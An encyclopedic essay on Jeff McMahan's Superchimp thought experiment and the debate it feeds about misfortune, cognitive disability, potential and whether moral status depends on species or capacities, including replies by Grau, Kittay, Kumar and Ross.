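# McMahan's Superchimp: cognitive enhancement, misfortune and moral status

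## The questions behind the thought experiment

The Superchimp is a thought experiment in moral philosophy that Jeff McMahan introduced in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996). Genetic engineering gives a chimpanzee the mind of a normal ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. McMahan thinks the animal is now clearly unfortunate, and he uses the case to argue against the common view that a being's species sets the standard for judging how well or badly off it is.

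McMahan was writing mainly about people rather than chimpanzees, specifically people with what he later called radical cognitive limitation. Their psychological capacities and potential are, from the start of life, no higher than those of the most developed animals. He wanted to know whether these people are badly off in a way that gives them a claim of justice to special compensation.

### The compensation problem

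People differ in their natural endowments, and many of these differences affect how good a life they can have. A person born blind can never see an Alpine landscape or a painting. Many egalitarians think society ought to make up for such disadvantages because nobody deserves them. John Rawls wrote that undeserved inequalities "call for redress", and Allen Buchanan has argued that justice may one day require genetic intervention as well as the redistribution of resources. On this view, a person's claim to help should grow with the severity of the disadvantage. McMahan finds these arguments plausible for a broad range of genetic disadvantages, but he doubts them for the most severe ones, where one would expect the claim to be strongest.

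McMahan considers three grounds for compensating people with severe cognitive disabilities. He quickly sets aside the first, that a particular agent wrongfully harmed them. Most of these disabilities have natural causes that nobody could foresee, few such lives are worse than no life at all, and without the act that caused the disability, a different child would usually have been born rather than the same child with a better mind. The second is a noncomparative argument, on which these people have a claim because their lives are bad in absolute terms. The third is a comparative argument, which requires only that their lives be worse than most. The noncomparative argument needs a supporting principle, and McMahan's main example is Derek Parfit's Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

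Most people understandably think these lives are unfortunate. People with radical cognitive limitation depend on others for everything, which leaves them vulnerable to neglect and abuse. They spend adolescence and adulthood in a condition that suits only infancy. Most important for McMahan, a being's cognitive and emotional capacities determine which goods it can have, and these people's capacities rule out deep personal relations, achievement, knowledge and aesthetic pleasure. Even so, such a life may not feel bad to the person living it. As far as anyone can tell, it feels much as early infancy felt to everyone else.

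But a dog cannot have those goods either. If a low ceiling on well-being is a misfortune, then most animals are unfortunate, and a principle that directs extra resources to the badly off should direct them to dogs and mice as well. Restricting the principle to human beings would avoid this but looks arbitrary. Almost nobody accepts the conclusion. McMahan mentions one possible exception, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who reputedly let his cat have his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person.

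The comparative argument meets the same obstacle. Animals are among the least advantaged beings, through no fault of their own, yet hardly anyone thinks equality requires us to raise them towards our level. Philosophers usually explain the exclusion by pointing to what animals lack, such as rationality, autonomy or the ability to enter agreements. People with radical cognitive limitation lack these too, so this explanation also excludes them from the sphere of justice. McMahan draws the odd corollary that if medicine could one day give these people ordinary minds, justice could not require it, because the capacities that bring a being within the scope of justice cannot also be goods that justice owes to beings who lack them. These conclusions depend on excluding animals from justice. Someone who thinks that every being capable of suffering has claims of justice can accept that both groups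 have a claim to compensation, however much that demands of us.

McMahan later wrote in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009) that he knew of no egalitarian philosopher who argues that cognitively normal people should accept significant sacrifices to raise the well-being of people with radical cognitive limitations. He suspected that the belief in their equal status is less deeply held than people suppose. This silence is weak evidence for his suspicion, because societies have long hidden such people away in institutions, and the silence could come from the same neglect.

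McMahan still holds that beneficence requires attention to their interests, and that everyone has reason to respect their families' love and commitment. He apologises to those families near the start of the article, knowing that much of it will be painful to read.

### Well-being and fortune

McMahan explains why a dog has no claim to compensation by distinguishing well-being from fortune, which people conflate in ordinary talk. Well-being is how good a being's life is for it in absolute terms. Fortune is his technical term for how well or badly off the being is, which depends on how its well-being compares with some standard. He was dissatisfied with the word because it suggests outside luck, but he found no better one in English.

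His example is a contented dog. Its well-being is low enough that a normal human adult with no more would be very badly off, yet the dog may be flourishing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the dog's life scores 10 for well-being and the best life open to it scores 12. A woman whose life also scores 10, when a life scoring 100 is open to her, is very badly off even though her well-being is the same as the dog's.

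If principles of compensation are based on fortune and not on well-being, as McMahan believes, the common attitude to animals makes sense. The implications for people with radical cognitive limitation depend on the standard used to judge their fortune. A man with this condition whose life also scores 10 is as badly off as the woman if he is measured against what is open to human beings with typical minds, but he is doing about as well as the dog if he is measured against what his own mind has ever made possible. The first standard, which uses the capacities typical of his species, is what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, and the Superchimp is one of his counterexamples to it. If the individual's own capacities and potential are the right measure, the noncomparative argument for compensation fails, because its premise that these people are badly off would be false of many of them.

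By 2009 McMahan had found a positive use for the idea. People with radical cognitive limitation cannot be made equal to everyone else in well-being, so he proposes equality of fortune, meaning that they should stand as high on the scale of what is possible for them as others stand on theirs. He accepts that the principle would extend to animals, and thinks it would mainly require us to leave them alone. That would be a large change, given how many animals people raise for food.

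### Misfortune and moral status

A being's moral status determines how strong a duty others have, for the being's own sake, not to harm, kill or sacrifice it. This is a separate question from how well off the being is. A utilitarian who weighs only good and bad experiences can do without the notion of moral status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out. Philosophers who use it generally mean a set of rights that some beings have and others lack.

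This literature distinguishes persons from human beings. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, uses "person" for an individual whose psychological capacities are above a certain threshold of self-consciousness and minimal rationality. By this definition, an intelligent Martian would be a person, but a newborn baby is not yet one. In this discussion, "people" with radical cognitive limitation means human beings, whether or not they are persons in the technical sense.

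Inviolability is protection against being sacrificed for the greater benefit of others. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) treats it as a matter of degree. The more it takes to justify sacrificing a being, the more inviolable that being is. Taken literally, inviolability would be absolute, but McMahan argues that few people believe it is. Most would allow the killing of one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent the killing of a very large number of others.

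The same paper gives a short account of time-relative interests, which McMahan had developed earlier to explain how bad death is for different beings. A time-relative interest is an interest in one's own future, discounted to the extent that one's psychological connection to one's future self is weak. An abortion late in pregnancy may deprive a conscious fetus of seventy good years, but on McMahan's view the fetus has only a weak interest in those years, because almost nothing in its present mind would link it to the adult who lived them. The strength of such an interest measures how much a being has at stake in its own future, which is again different from how fortunate it is.

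A simple case shows that a being's misfortune does not determine its moral status. A surgeon needs a heart to save a dying patient. In a sanctuary nearby lives a healthy chimpanzee with a good life. In the next ward lies a man who is friendless, destitute and in constant pain. Most people, McMahan reports, think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, and hardly anyone would let the surgeon kill the man for his heart. So common opinion gives the man far stronger protection than the chimpanzee, even though he is much worse off. Neither making the chimpanzee miserable nor curing the man would remove this difference. In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (2015), Christopher Grau defends the relevance of species to misfortune against McMahan, but he too calls judgments of deprivation and judgments of moral status "logically distinct", meaning that one can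 hold that species matters to deprivation and deny that it matters to moral status.

### Who the argument is about

McMahan's claims have always been about a narrow group. In 1996 he limited them to conditions that are severe and congenital, with a cause present at or shortly after conception, and said that none of his claims applied to people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities. The later papers also exclude anyone who once had higher capacities, such as a person with dementia, and anyone with the potential to develop them, such as an ordinary infant.

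McMahan changed his name for the group several times. In the 1996 article he used "congenitally severely cognitively impaired", and both there and in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he also used "retarded", now an offensive word. He switched to "radically cognitively impaired" in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) and to "radically cognitively limited" in 2009. He calls this last term ugly but explains that he coined it because words like "impaired" and "deficient" imply a comparison with what is normal for the human species. That is a good reason, because he and his opponents disagree about whether the species is the right comparison, and using the older labels presupposes that it is.

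McMahan's definition of the group also became broader. In 1996 he described individuals who lack self-consciousness and are almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings and to other people. His 2009 definition covers people with capacities up to the level of chimpanzees, to whom he grants some self-consciousness, some understanding of signs and some reasoning about means and ends.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher who has written extensively on cognitive disability, doubts that anyone can identify the group. She questions whether we can say with certainty that any individual human has the cognitive capacities of an animal, and she writes of the comparison itself, "I do not know what that means."

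McMahan first answered her briefly in 2005. Some infants are born with anencephaly, a condition in which the cerebral hemispheres are missing and there is no capacity for consciousness. McMahan thinks it would be surprising if no human brain ever stopped developing somewhere in the long range between theirs and an ordinary person's. The fuller reply, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, starts from the fact that the brain of a fetus develops gradually, from no psychological capacity to capacities well above any ape's. A newly conscious fetus of seven months has no self-consciousness, no grasp of words or signs, no sociality and no means-end reasoning, while an adult chimpanzee has some of each. A genetic defect or an injury could permanently arrest the brain's development at that stage. The body might still grow to adulthood, producing a human being with lower capacities than a chimpanzee's.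 McMahan adds that anyone who rejects the comparison should name a capacity that the fetus has and the chimpanzee lacks, and explain why it matters morally.

This gives the comparison a meaning and makes it likely that some such human beings exist. The comparison works best at the very bottom of the range, where every capacity is lower. Higher up, people's capacities are uneven. Kittay reports that some people with severe cognitive disabilities show unmistakable signs of appreciating music, and McMahan concedes that if no animal can do this, those people may fall outside his definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts for the sake of argument that his reply succeeds and still finds a "daunting uncertainty" in applying the category to any actual person. Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence of self-awareness or practical reason, and tests can miss thought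 that is not expressed in speech. Philosophers can still use a stipulated case to debate what misfortune consists in, but a decision about a particular patient cannot be made that way.

### From the 1996 article to the papers of 2009

McMahan returned to these questions over thirteen years, sometimes for different purposes. *The Ethics of Killing* uses the Superchimp again, now as a newborn chimpanzee that receives gene therapy. McMahan asks there how bad death is for those who have already gained much from life, and to answer he needs a measure of how fortunate a whole life has been. *Our Fellow Creatures*, from a collection in memory of the philosopher James Rachels, is mostly about moral status. McMahan defends moral individualism, the view that how others may treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to, and he discusses misfortune in about a page.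 *Radical Cognitive Limitation* covers both misfortune and moral status. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* concentrates on what makes a being inviolable. McMahan traces this problem to his work on abortion as a graduate student, when he began to doubt that liberal views about the fetus were consistent with common beliefs about people with radical cognitive limitation.

In McMahan's 1996 article, the Superchimp is a counterexample to an account of misfortune and does not bear directly on moral status. McMahan discusses moral status only in the last section, in remarks he calls "schematic and tentative", and does not mention the chimpanzee there. His 2002 book also separates the two topics. The Superchimp appears in the chapter on death, and the main discussion of why killing is wrong begins in the next chapter.

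## Does misfortune depend on species?

### The species as the standard

A life that is good for a dog would be terrible for a human being, and most people would explain this by what is normal for each species. The crudest version of this idea compares a being's well-being with the average for its species. McMahan rejects it because we want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate in periods when almost every human life was short and miserable. The Species Norm Account instead compares a being's well-being with the levels that the capacities normal for its species make possible. By this measure a starving medieval peasant was badly off even if her neighbours were starving too, because normal human capacities make far better lives possible.

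The account is attractive because it supports the common opinion that a contented dog is not unfortunate but a human being with the same mind and well-being is. It draws on an idea close to Aristotle's, that each species has its own good and that a member who falls far short of it has failed to become what it should be. McMahan notices that this idea might have the strange consequence that a dog engineered to think like a human being counts as a monster rather than a lucky dog.

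McMahan's first counterexample is the infant with anencephaly, who falls further short of the human good than anyone else. The account seems to imply that this infant is the worst off of all, yet a being that can never be conscious is no worse off than a plant. A defender can reply by restricting the account to beings capable of well-being. McMahan allows this and turns to an animal that is certainly capable of it.

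### The chimpanzee that loses a child's mind

In the 1996 version, the Superchimp has the mind of a ten-year-old child and uses it for some years before the brain damage. Afterwards its mental life is just like that of the chimpanzees around it. In a variant, the animal keeps its capacities but never uses them because someone keeps it constantly drugged. The 2002 version omits the drugging. In that version, the gene therapy makes the newborn's brain continue developing as a human brain does, and the animal reaches the level of a ten-year-old as an adult.

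Under the Species Norm Account, the standard for this animal is the life an ordinary chimpanzee's mind makes possible. The animal is still doing well by that standard after the damage, so the account implies that it is no more unfortunate than its companions. McMahan thinks it is clearly unfortunate, just as a human being would be after a comparable loss.

A defender can reply that the brain damage harmed the animal without leaving it badly off, just as a multimillionaire who loses a million dollars suffers a real loss but is still rich. In 1996 McMahan remarked only that this reply is unavailable to anyone who regards the enhanced chimpanzee as a monster, since on that view the damage brought it closer to its proper good. In 2002 he granted that the account can recognise the loss, but argued that the comparison with the millionaire is wrong. If a ten-year-old child suffered the same brain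 damage and ended at the same level, nobody would think that the child had suffered a setback but was still well off. The child and the chimpanzee started at the same level and ended at the same level, and McMahan finds it arbitrary that species alone should make one state unfortunate and the other not. He still thinks the child is worse off, which makes sense if lost potential counts, because the child would have gone on to develop an adult mind.

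His verdict is most persuasive in the drugged variant. That animal still has a child's mind and could use it again if the drugging stopped, so it seems irrelevant that its companions have no such mind.

Still, the first stage of the example refutes only the claim that species is the sole standard for misfortune. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggested to McMahan that the account might give one sufficient condition for being unfortunate and allow others. The damaged Superchimp could then be unfortunate because of what it has lost, even though it meets the norm for chimpanzees. McMahan accepts that the first stage doesn't refute this weaker version, so he needs the second stage to do so.

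### When the norm moves

Suppose that the enhancement is heritable, and that scientists produce some enhanced chimpanzees while the species is endangered. The enhanced animals breed with the others and eventually outnumber them. A normal chimpanzee now has the capacities of a ten-year-old child, and unenhanced chimpanzees fall far below the norm.

The table follows one ordinary chimpanzee through the change. All the numbers are invented, and McMahan does not simplify fortune to a percentage as the table does.

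| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chimpanzees | 100 | 40 |
| Enhanced chimpanzees | 0 | 160 |
| Best well-being open to a mind normal for the species | 20 | 60 |
| This chimpanzee's well-being | 16 | 16 |
| Its well-being as a share of the species standard | 80% | 27% |
| Its well-being as a share of the best its own mind allows | 80% | 80% |

The chimpanzee eats, plays and sleeps as it did before, but under the Species Norm Account it is now badly off. McMahan calls this conclusion absurd. Shiffrin's weaker version of the account does not avoid it, because if falling far below the norm is sufficient for misfortune, the chimpanzee is unfortunate regardless of any other standards.

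A defender of the species-norm account could say that the enhanced chimpanzees are a new species with its own norm. McMahan answers that if a large heritable improvement in the mind can create a new species, an equally large heritable deficit should too. People whose cognitive disabilities are genetic and heritable would then not be human, and on the account they would no longer count as unfortunate by the human standard. In 2002 he adds that biologists do not classify animals this way. The first enhanced chimpanzees would have chimpanzee parents and could breed with other chimpanzees. A defender might reply that the new species begins only after the two strains have separated over many generations. But then the ordinary chimpanzees would be unfortunate until the split and stop being unfortunate after it, again without any change in their lives.

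Evolution has already moved the norm for our species, though far more slowly. In 2009 McMahan pointed out that the earliest human beings may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, though he says he does not know the facts. If the standard for a species rises as its members develop, those ancestors' lives have kept getting worse since they died. The norm might instead be fixed near our level, because most of the human beings who have ever lived may have had minds like ours. But McMahan finds it hard to see how our greater numbers could affect how well off our ancestors were.

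A defender could try to keep the norm fixed by saying that human beings are *supposed* to have high capacities, whatever the statistics at a given time. McMahan thinks the account really rests on this idea, and that the idea begs the question. Nobody would call a person unfortunate for lacking a bad trait that nearly all human beings share. So the norm already includes a judgment about which traits it is bad to lack, which is the judgment the account was meant to support.

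### The search for a better standard

Perhaps species matters only because it limits what an individual could have been. The Individual Possibility Account compares a being's well-being with the well-being it could have if it had the highest capacities it might in principle have been born with. A man with radical cognitive limitation could have been born with an ordinary human mind, but a dog could not, so on this account only the man is unfortunate.

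This account depends on the man being the same individual in both histories. He is the same if an accident early in development caused his condition. But if the cause lies in his genes, the changes needed for an ordinary mind might have produced someone else. Two people with identical minds and lives would then differ in fortune because their conditions had different causes. One could reply that future genetic techniques might have given either of them an ordinary mind without replacing him. But if engineering can do that for a human being, it can do it for a chimpanzee, as in the Superchimp case. It could presumably have given the rest of us better minds too, in which case everyone would be unfortunate.

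McMahan then considers standards taken from the individual's actual life. He imagines that Bertrand Russell and a very dull man each have a stroke that leaves them with the mind and well-being of a contented dog. Most people would think this worse for Russell, although both men belong to the same species and have the same well-being. Their present capacities cannot explain the difference, since both are doing well by the standard of what their damaged brains allow. The difference seems to depend on how far each man has fallen. The Peak Capacity Account therefore measures a being against the highest capacities it has ever had. In the invented numbers, a damaged Superchimp with a well-being of 16 is badly off because its mind once made 60 possible.

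This account fails for an infant whose brain stops developing after an injury. The infant never has more than an infant's capacities, and it may do as well as those capacities allow for the rest of its life. The account therefore implies that the infant is not unfortunate, which makes it hard to explain why, for the infant's own sake, nobody should cause such an injury. McMahan therefore adds potential to the account. His Native Potential Account, which he renamed the Intrinsic Potential Account in 2002, assesses a being's fortune relative to the highest capacities it has had or natively had the potential to have. The injured infant is unfortunate because it lost the potential for an adult mind. The Superchimp is also unfortunate, but an ordinary chimpanzee is not, no matter how many other chimpanzees are enhanced.

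McMahan raises several difficulties for his own account. One is that an ordinary healthy infant is far below its potential but is not unfortunate. He answers that potential counts only when a being has failed to realise it, and the infant is still too young to have failed. (The Species Norm Account faces the same problem with infants. A defender could set a separate norm for each age, but decline is normal in extreme old age, so senility would no longer count as a misfortune.) Another difficulty is that Russell seems worse off than the injured infant, even if the infant had the potential for an equally fine mind. McMahan therefore gives a loss of capacities more weight than an equal loss of potential.

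A harder case for McMahan involves two infants who will not develop further, one because of an injury and the other because of a condition present from conception. His account implies that only the injured infant is unfortunate, and he admits that this looks arbitrary. He imagines that doctors can either repair the injured infant's brain or enlarge the other infant's, but not both. Repair seems more important to him, and he takes this as a sign that the infants' different histories matter. This is weak evidence, because someone who doubts that history matters will probably see no reason to prefer either child.

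### If technology can raise a mind

The account needs a way to distinguish a being's own potential from potential that comes from outside, and McMahan has never found one that satisfies him. The Superchimp case shows why this matters. The animal came to have a child's mind, so in some sense it must have had the potential for one before it was treated. Every other chimpanzee in a world with that therapy has the same potential. If that potential counts, the invention of the therapy makes all of them terribly unfortunate, including those that never receive it.

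The natural response, that potential must lie in the being's own constitution, is stricter than our ordinary judgments. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that a child born without working eyes had the potential to see. When a drug supplies a chemical that a brain lacks, we say that it awakens abilities that were already there. McMahan asks whether a treatment that made the brain grow new tissue, or a graft from another brain, would be so different. If not, people with radical cognitive limitation would have the potential for ordinary minds as soon as the treatment existed, and so would chimpanzees. He could drop potential altogether, but that would bring back the Peak Capacity Account and its mistake about the injured infant. In 1996 he wrote that he was "at present unable" to draw principled limits, and he proceeded on the assumption that they could be drawn.

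In 2002 he tried again, this time distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic potential. One proposal, adapted from the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, is that a being has the intrinsic potential for whatever it can become in its normal environment. A seed has the potential to become a plant even during a drought, because drought is not normal. But surgery is now part of the normal environment for babies with certain heart defects. A baby with such a defect would therefore have the intrinsic potential to grow up today, while an identical baby a century ago would have lacked it. This makes intrinsic potential depend on technology, which it was not supposed to do.

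Another proposal is that the being must have an internal programme for building the physical basis of the capacity. This works well for clear cases, such as a healthy fetus that will grow eyes. It is much harder to apply to a fetus whose brain will develop normally except that it lacks one necessary chemical. The chemical could count as something like food, which every fetus gets from outside, or as part of the physical basis of thought. Gene therapy is no easier to classify. The new brain tissue would grow from within, but the instructions might come from a dormant gene that the therapy switches on or from a new gene that it inserts. It is hard to believe that a being's fortune depends on which of these happens.

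Even a sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic potential would not be enough. McMahan imagines the discovery that dogs have always had a latent capacity for self-consciousness and rationality, which emerges only if someone trains a dog intensively from puppyhood. The training has no visible effect for the first few years, but after five or six years the dog has the mind of a four-year-old child. This potential would be intrinsic by any reasonable test, and nearly every dog in history would have failed to realise it. McMahan's account therefore implies that dogs have been unfortunate all along, which he finds very hard to believe.

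McMahan tries to soften the result by arguing that a being whose mind was never much developed cannot be gravely unfortunate. The dogs would then be only slightly unfortunate, and the gap between the infants in the cots would shrink too. But the same reasoning applies to a fetus that loses its potential because its mother knowingly takes a drug that will leave it with severe cognitive disabilities. If that misfortune is also slight, the account gives little support to the strong and widespread belief that she acts wrongly. McMahan ends the discussion without a solution and says that no other view he knows explains all of these judgments either.

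### Species as one standard among several

Grau thinks McMahan gave up too early on judging misfortune by species. He sees nothing arbitrary in the different verdicts on the child and the Superchimp. People ordinarily judge deprivation partly by species, so the verdict on the chimpanzee may be a plausible consequence of this common-sense view rather than a counterexample to it. Grau also accepts that a being can be deprived by comparison with its own capacities. On his hybrid view, the damaged Superchimp is deprived only by this standard, while the child is also deprived by the standard for human beings. He is inclined to think that the two deprivations add up. This view deals with the first stage of the example. It also lets Grau say that a person with radical cognitive limitation is unfortunate even if his life is as good as his own mind allows, which McMahan cannot easily say.

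Kittay had made a similar objection in her 2005 article. Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, reconstructs it with a story about speed. A drug lets a boy grow up to run as fast as a cougar, and race organisers ban him. An accident then slows him to the pace of a good human sprinter, so he can compete. The same loss would be a disaster for a cougar, which could no longer hunt. Kittay concludes that species affects how bad a loss is, and asks why losing mental ability should be different from losing speed. She adds that the Superchimp was probably lonely while enhanced, as an outsider among both humans and chimpanzees, and that after the damage it can at least live a normal chimpanzee's life.

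Ross answers the point about speed with the example of a cougar in a zoo. It belongs to the same species as a wild cougar, but its keepers feed it, so losing its speed is no disaster. How bad the loss is depends on what the animal needs in its surroundings, and species is only a rough guide to that. This seems right. On loneliness, he replies that McMahan's example assumes the enhanced animal had a better life than before the enhancement, so a miserable Superchimp is a different example. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a plague prevents almost all human beings from ever developing into persons. If one of the few remaining persons lost her higher capacities, she would fit in better with her neighbours, but she would still be deeply unfortunate.

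The second stage of the Superchimp case is harder for Grau, because he has to accept that the ordinary chimpanzees become deprived in one respect. He denies that this is absurd. Suppose genetic enhancement makes human beings far more intelligent than we are, and a child is then born with what we would call normal intelligence. Grau thinks we could reasonably call this a tragic deprivation. Calling it that would seem absurd only if we had come to think of the enhanced people as a different kind of being.

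McMahan had discussed a similar case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in 1996. In it, you wake up to find that everyone else's mental capacities have greatly increased overnight. McMahan agrees that you would be unfortunate, because you would be lonely, at a serious disadvantage in competition with others, and aggrieved at missing a benefit that everyone you compare yourself with had received. The ordinary chimpanzees have none of these troubles. The enhanced ones do not exclude them or harm them by competing with them, and an ordinary chimpanzee does not see itself as a member of a group that has surpassed it. Grau's child would have most of these troubles, so one can agree that the child is unfortunate without agreeing that the chimpanzees are.

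Grau's better objection is that McMahan himself allows comparisons with groups. McMahan accepts that someone among the poorest tenth of Americans may be unfortunate for an American, even if she is better off than most people who have ever lived. He also thinks his own inability to fly is not a misfortune, because nobody else can fly. By 2002 he treated such comparisons as a legitimate second part of his account, with nations, social classes and peer groups as possible comparison classes. Grau asks why species should not be on the list. He adds that if persons in general became much more intelligent, an unchanged person would be unfortunate by McMahan's comparative standard, much as the unchanged chimpanzee is on the Species Norm Account.

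McMahan can accept this result for persons, as he already does for the person who wakes up. His best reason for leaving species off the list is another case from 1996, in which the members of a small colony on a distant planet, with hardly any contact with Earth, learn that everyone on Earth has become far more intelligent. McMahan doubts that they would think themselves unfortunate, though they would if the rest of their own colony had changed. The colonists and the people on Earth belong to the same species, so misfortune in these cases seems to depend on whom people live among and identify with. Grau could insist that the colonists have become deprived in one respect without feeling it. But if deprivations add up, he must also say that the chimpanzee in the table is worse off than before, though nothing has happened to it.

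The appeal to identification may help Grau in the case that matters most to him. McMahan says that people with radical cognitive limitation cannot identify with a group any more than chimpanzees can, so they are not unfortunate by comparison either. But he says only that a person's own identification *normally* fixes the comparison class, and he adds that *we* do not identify ordinary chimpanzees with the enhanced ones. Many people do identify a child who has radical cognitive limitation with other human beings, and her parents almost certainly do. If their identification counts, she can be unfortunate by comparison with other people even though the ordinary chimpanzee is not unfortunate by comparison with the Superchimps.

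McMahan replies that this would still give her no claim to compensation. People compare themselves with all sorts of groups, and he thinks what justice requires cannot depend on anything so variable. He says the same of the poor American, whose misfortune relative to other Americans does not by itself put her among the worst off from the standpoint of justice. So Grau may well be right that these lives are unfortunate in a sense that a contented chimpanzee's is not. To revive the argument for compensation, Grau would also have to show that misfortune in this sense matters to justice.

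## Does moral status depend on species or on capacities?

Suppose the surgeon who needs a heart finds the Superchimp at the sanctuary, before its brain damage. It has the mind of a ten-year-old, so it understands that it has a future and can plead for its life. Many people who would let the surgeon kill an ordinary chimpanzee to save a patient would surely not let her kill this one.

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan describes the treated animal as having the capacities of a person, but he uses the case to discuss how fortunate the animal is. Kumar (2008) reviews the book in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human* and applies the case to moral status. He asks what anyone could say to the Superchimp to justify treating her worse than human children with the same abilities.

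In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan imagines the discovery of a different animal, a genetic anomaly that is self-conscious and autonomous. He expects most people to agree that its moral status would be higher than other animals', and perhaps comparable to a human person's. Extending this verdict to the Superchimp is a safe inference. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan counts as a person any child who understands that it has a future and can act for reasons, correcting a critic who thought his view excluded ten-year-olds.

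If this is right, a being can have high moral status without being human. But being human might still be enough for high status. A club might admit anyone who passes a test, and also all the founder's descendants whether they pass or not. In the same way, all human beings might have high status regardless of their capacities, while other beings would need the capacities of a person.

McMahan (2000), in *Animals*, uses two imagined individuals to argue that species has no bearing on moral status. One has 99.9 per cent human genes, but its brain develops from chimpanzee genes. The other has 99.9 per cent chimpanzee genes, but its brain develops from human genes. If species settled moral status, the human being with a chimpanzee's mind would rank above the chimpanzee with a human mind, which McMahan finds highly implausible. A defender of species can reply that they rank equally, one because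 of its species and the other because of its mind. McMahan also imagines a range of individuals between a chimpanzee and a human being, each with one more human gene than the last. This case is harder for the defender to answer, because there may be no fact about which species an individual in the middle belongs to, and it is hard to believe that its protection from the surgeon depends on such a fact.

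### Why killing is wrong

McMahan explains the difference between the Superchimp and an ordinary chimpanzee with his Two-Tier account, which gives two separate reasons why killing is wrong. Persons are rational and autonomous, so each has authority over their own life, and killing a person against their will usurps that authority. All persons have this authority equally, so wrongful killings of persons are equally wrong, whether the victim is young or old, cheerful or melancholy.

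Most animals cannot think about or plan their future lives, so killing them does not violate this kind of authority. Killing them is still wrong to the extent that it deprives them of a good future, and how wrong it is depends on the strength of their time-relative interest in continuing to live. Others may weigh these interests against each other and kill one animal to save several, which they may not do to a person.

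If the wrongness of killing depended only on the victim's interests, it would be worse to kill the Superchimp than an ordinary chimpanzee, because the Superchimp has more to lose. But as Kumar points out in summarising the account, it would also be less wrong to kill a very old woman than a middle-aged one, which hardly anyone believes. The threshold avoids this result, but newborn babies fall below it. Kumar reports that the account permits killing a healthy orphaned infant for organs that would save other children, a conclusion McMahan finds disturbing.

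### Enhancing a chimpanzee in small steps

The therapy could consist of a hundred treatments, each of which improves the chimpanzee's mind very slightly. The Two-Tier account would then imply that the surgeon may kill the chimpanzee to save several patients until one particular treatment, but not after it. It is hard to see how such a slight improvement could matter so much morally.

Every child goes through a similar development, and McMahan discusses the problem in that form. A threshold low enough to include very young children would probably include ordinary chimpanzees too, while one high enough to exclude all animals would exclude young children. It is also unclear why capacities should matter so much for reaching the threshold and not at all beyond it. These are among seven challenges to the account that he lists and considers "quite powerful". Others concern the harm of death. Breaking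 someone's leg is worse than breaking a toe because it does more harm, so it is unclear why killing a person of twenty should be no worse than killing one of ninety, when death takes far more from the younger person.

McMahan proposes two thresholds as a partial solution. Below the lower one, only a being's interests count. Everyone above the upper one has the same very strong protection. Between them, protection grows with capacity. With invented numbers, the surgeon might have to save three patients to justify killing the chimpanzee after the twentieth treatment, thirty after the fiftieth and a thousand after the ninetieth. An ordinary chimpanzee may already be in the middle region, because McMahan places some of the higher animals there, along with very young children. Killing one would then need a stronger justification than its interests alone would require.

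This removes the sudden jump, but the upper threshold still causes a problem. If persons above it may not be sacrificed for those below, nobody may kill a person barely above it to save any number of individuals barely below it. McMahan finds this implausible when they differ so little. He could give up thresholds and let protection keep rising with capacity, but cleverer adults would then have stronger protection than others, which he calls "profoundly counterintuitive". He leaves the problem unsolved and says that our belief in equality seems to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations". The fully enhanced Superchimp is an easier case, because on any of these versions it has the same protection as a ten-year-old child.

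### The nature of the kind

People with radical cognitive limitation are the test case for whether being human is enough, because their capacities are below the threshold. McMahan's view of them follows from moral individualism, which he shares with Rachels. Rachels argued that if a human being's characteristics make it wrong to treat her in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat an animal with the same characteristics in that way. Far fewer people accept the converse, that if a chimpanzee's lack of certain characteristics makes it permissible to kill it for its heart, it should be permissible, other things being equal, to kill a human being who also lacks them.

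Many philosophers resist this with what McMahan calls the nature-of-the-kind argument. Carl Cohen, defending the use of animals in medical research, wrote that people whose disabilities prevent them from functioning as moral agents remain members of the moral community because "the issue is one of kind". According to this argument, it is human nature to be rational, so every human being has the status of a rational being. McMahan replies that if rationality were essential to being human, nobody could be human without it. If it is only typical of human beings, it is not part of the nature of those who lack it, so they cannot get their status from it.

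He adds a counterexample in which the argument lowers someone's standing. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, and all human beings deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them. For some unknown reason, God creates one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If individuals should be treated according to the nature of their kind, God ought to send her to Hell. Most people would think a just God would judge her by whether she was actually sinful. A defender could fairly reply that punishment must depend on individual desert while protection need not, but would then have to give up the general principle and explain why kinds matter only when they work in someone's favour.

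The second stage of the Superchimp case, in which enhanced chimpanzees become the majority, is a better counterexample. If belonging to a species whose normal members are persons is enough to have the moral status of a person, the remaining ordinary chimpanzees gain that status when enhanced chimpanzees outnumber them. It would then be wrong for the surgeon to kill an ordinary chimpanzee that it was permissible to kill before, even though that chimpanzee has not changed.

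Kumar grants that this would be decisive if "normal" were a statistical term, but he thinks it describes the life cycle that belongs to a kind of living thing. Most of the seeds in his garden may never germinate, but it is still the nature of each one to become a plant. On this view, the normal course of human life is rational self-governance, and respect for human life applies to everyone who is born human. He suggests that the Superchimp might belong to a new species with its own norms, but says that nobody could tell without observing a whole population of such animals. A solitary Superchimp facing the surgeon cannot wait for a population to exist, and its mind seems reason enough to spare it.

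Kumar's view explains a common belief that McMahan's account cannot. If gene therapy could correct a defect in a human fetus's brain, most people would think there was a reason to give it for the fetus's own sake, and no similar reason to enhance a dog. McMahan accepts that his account recognises no such difference.

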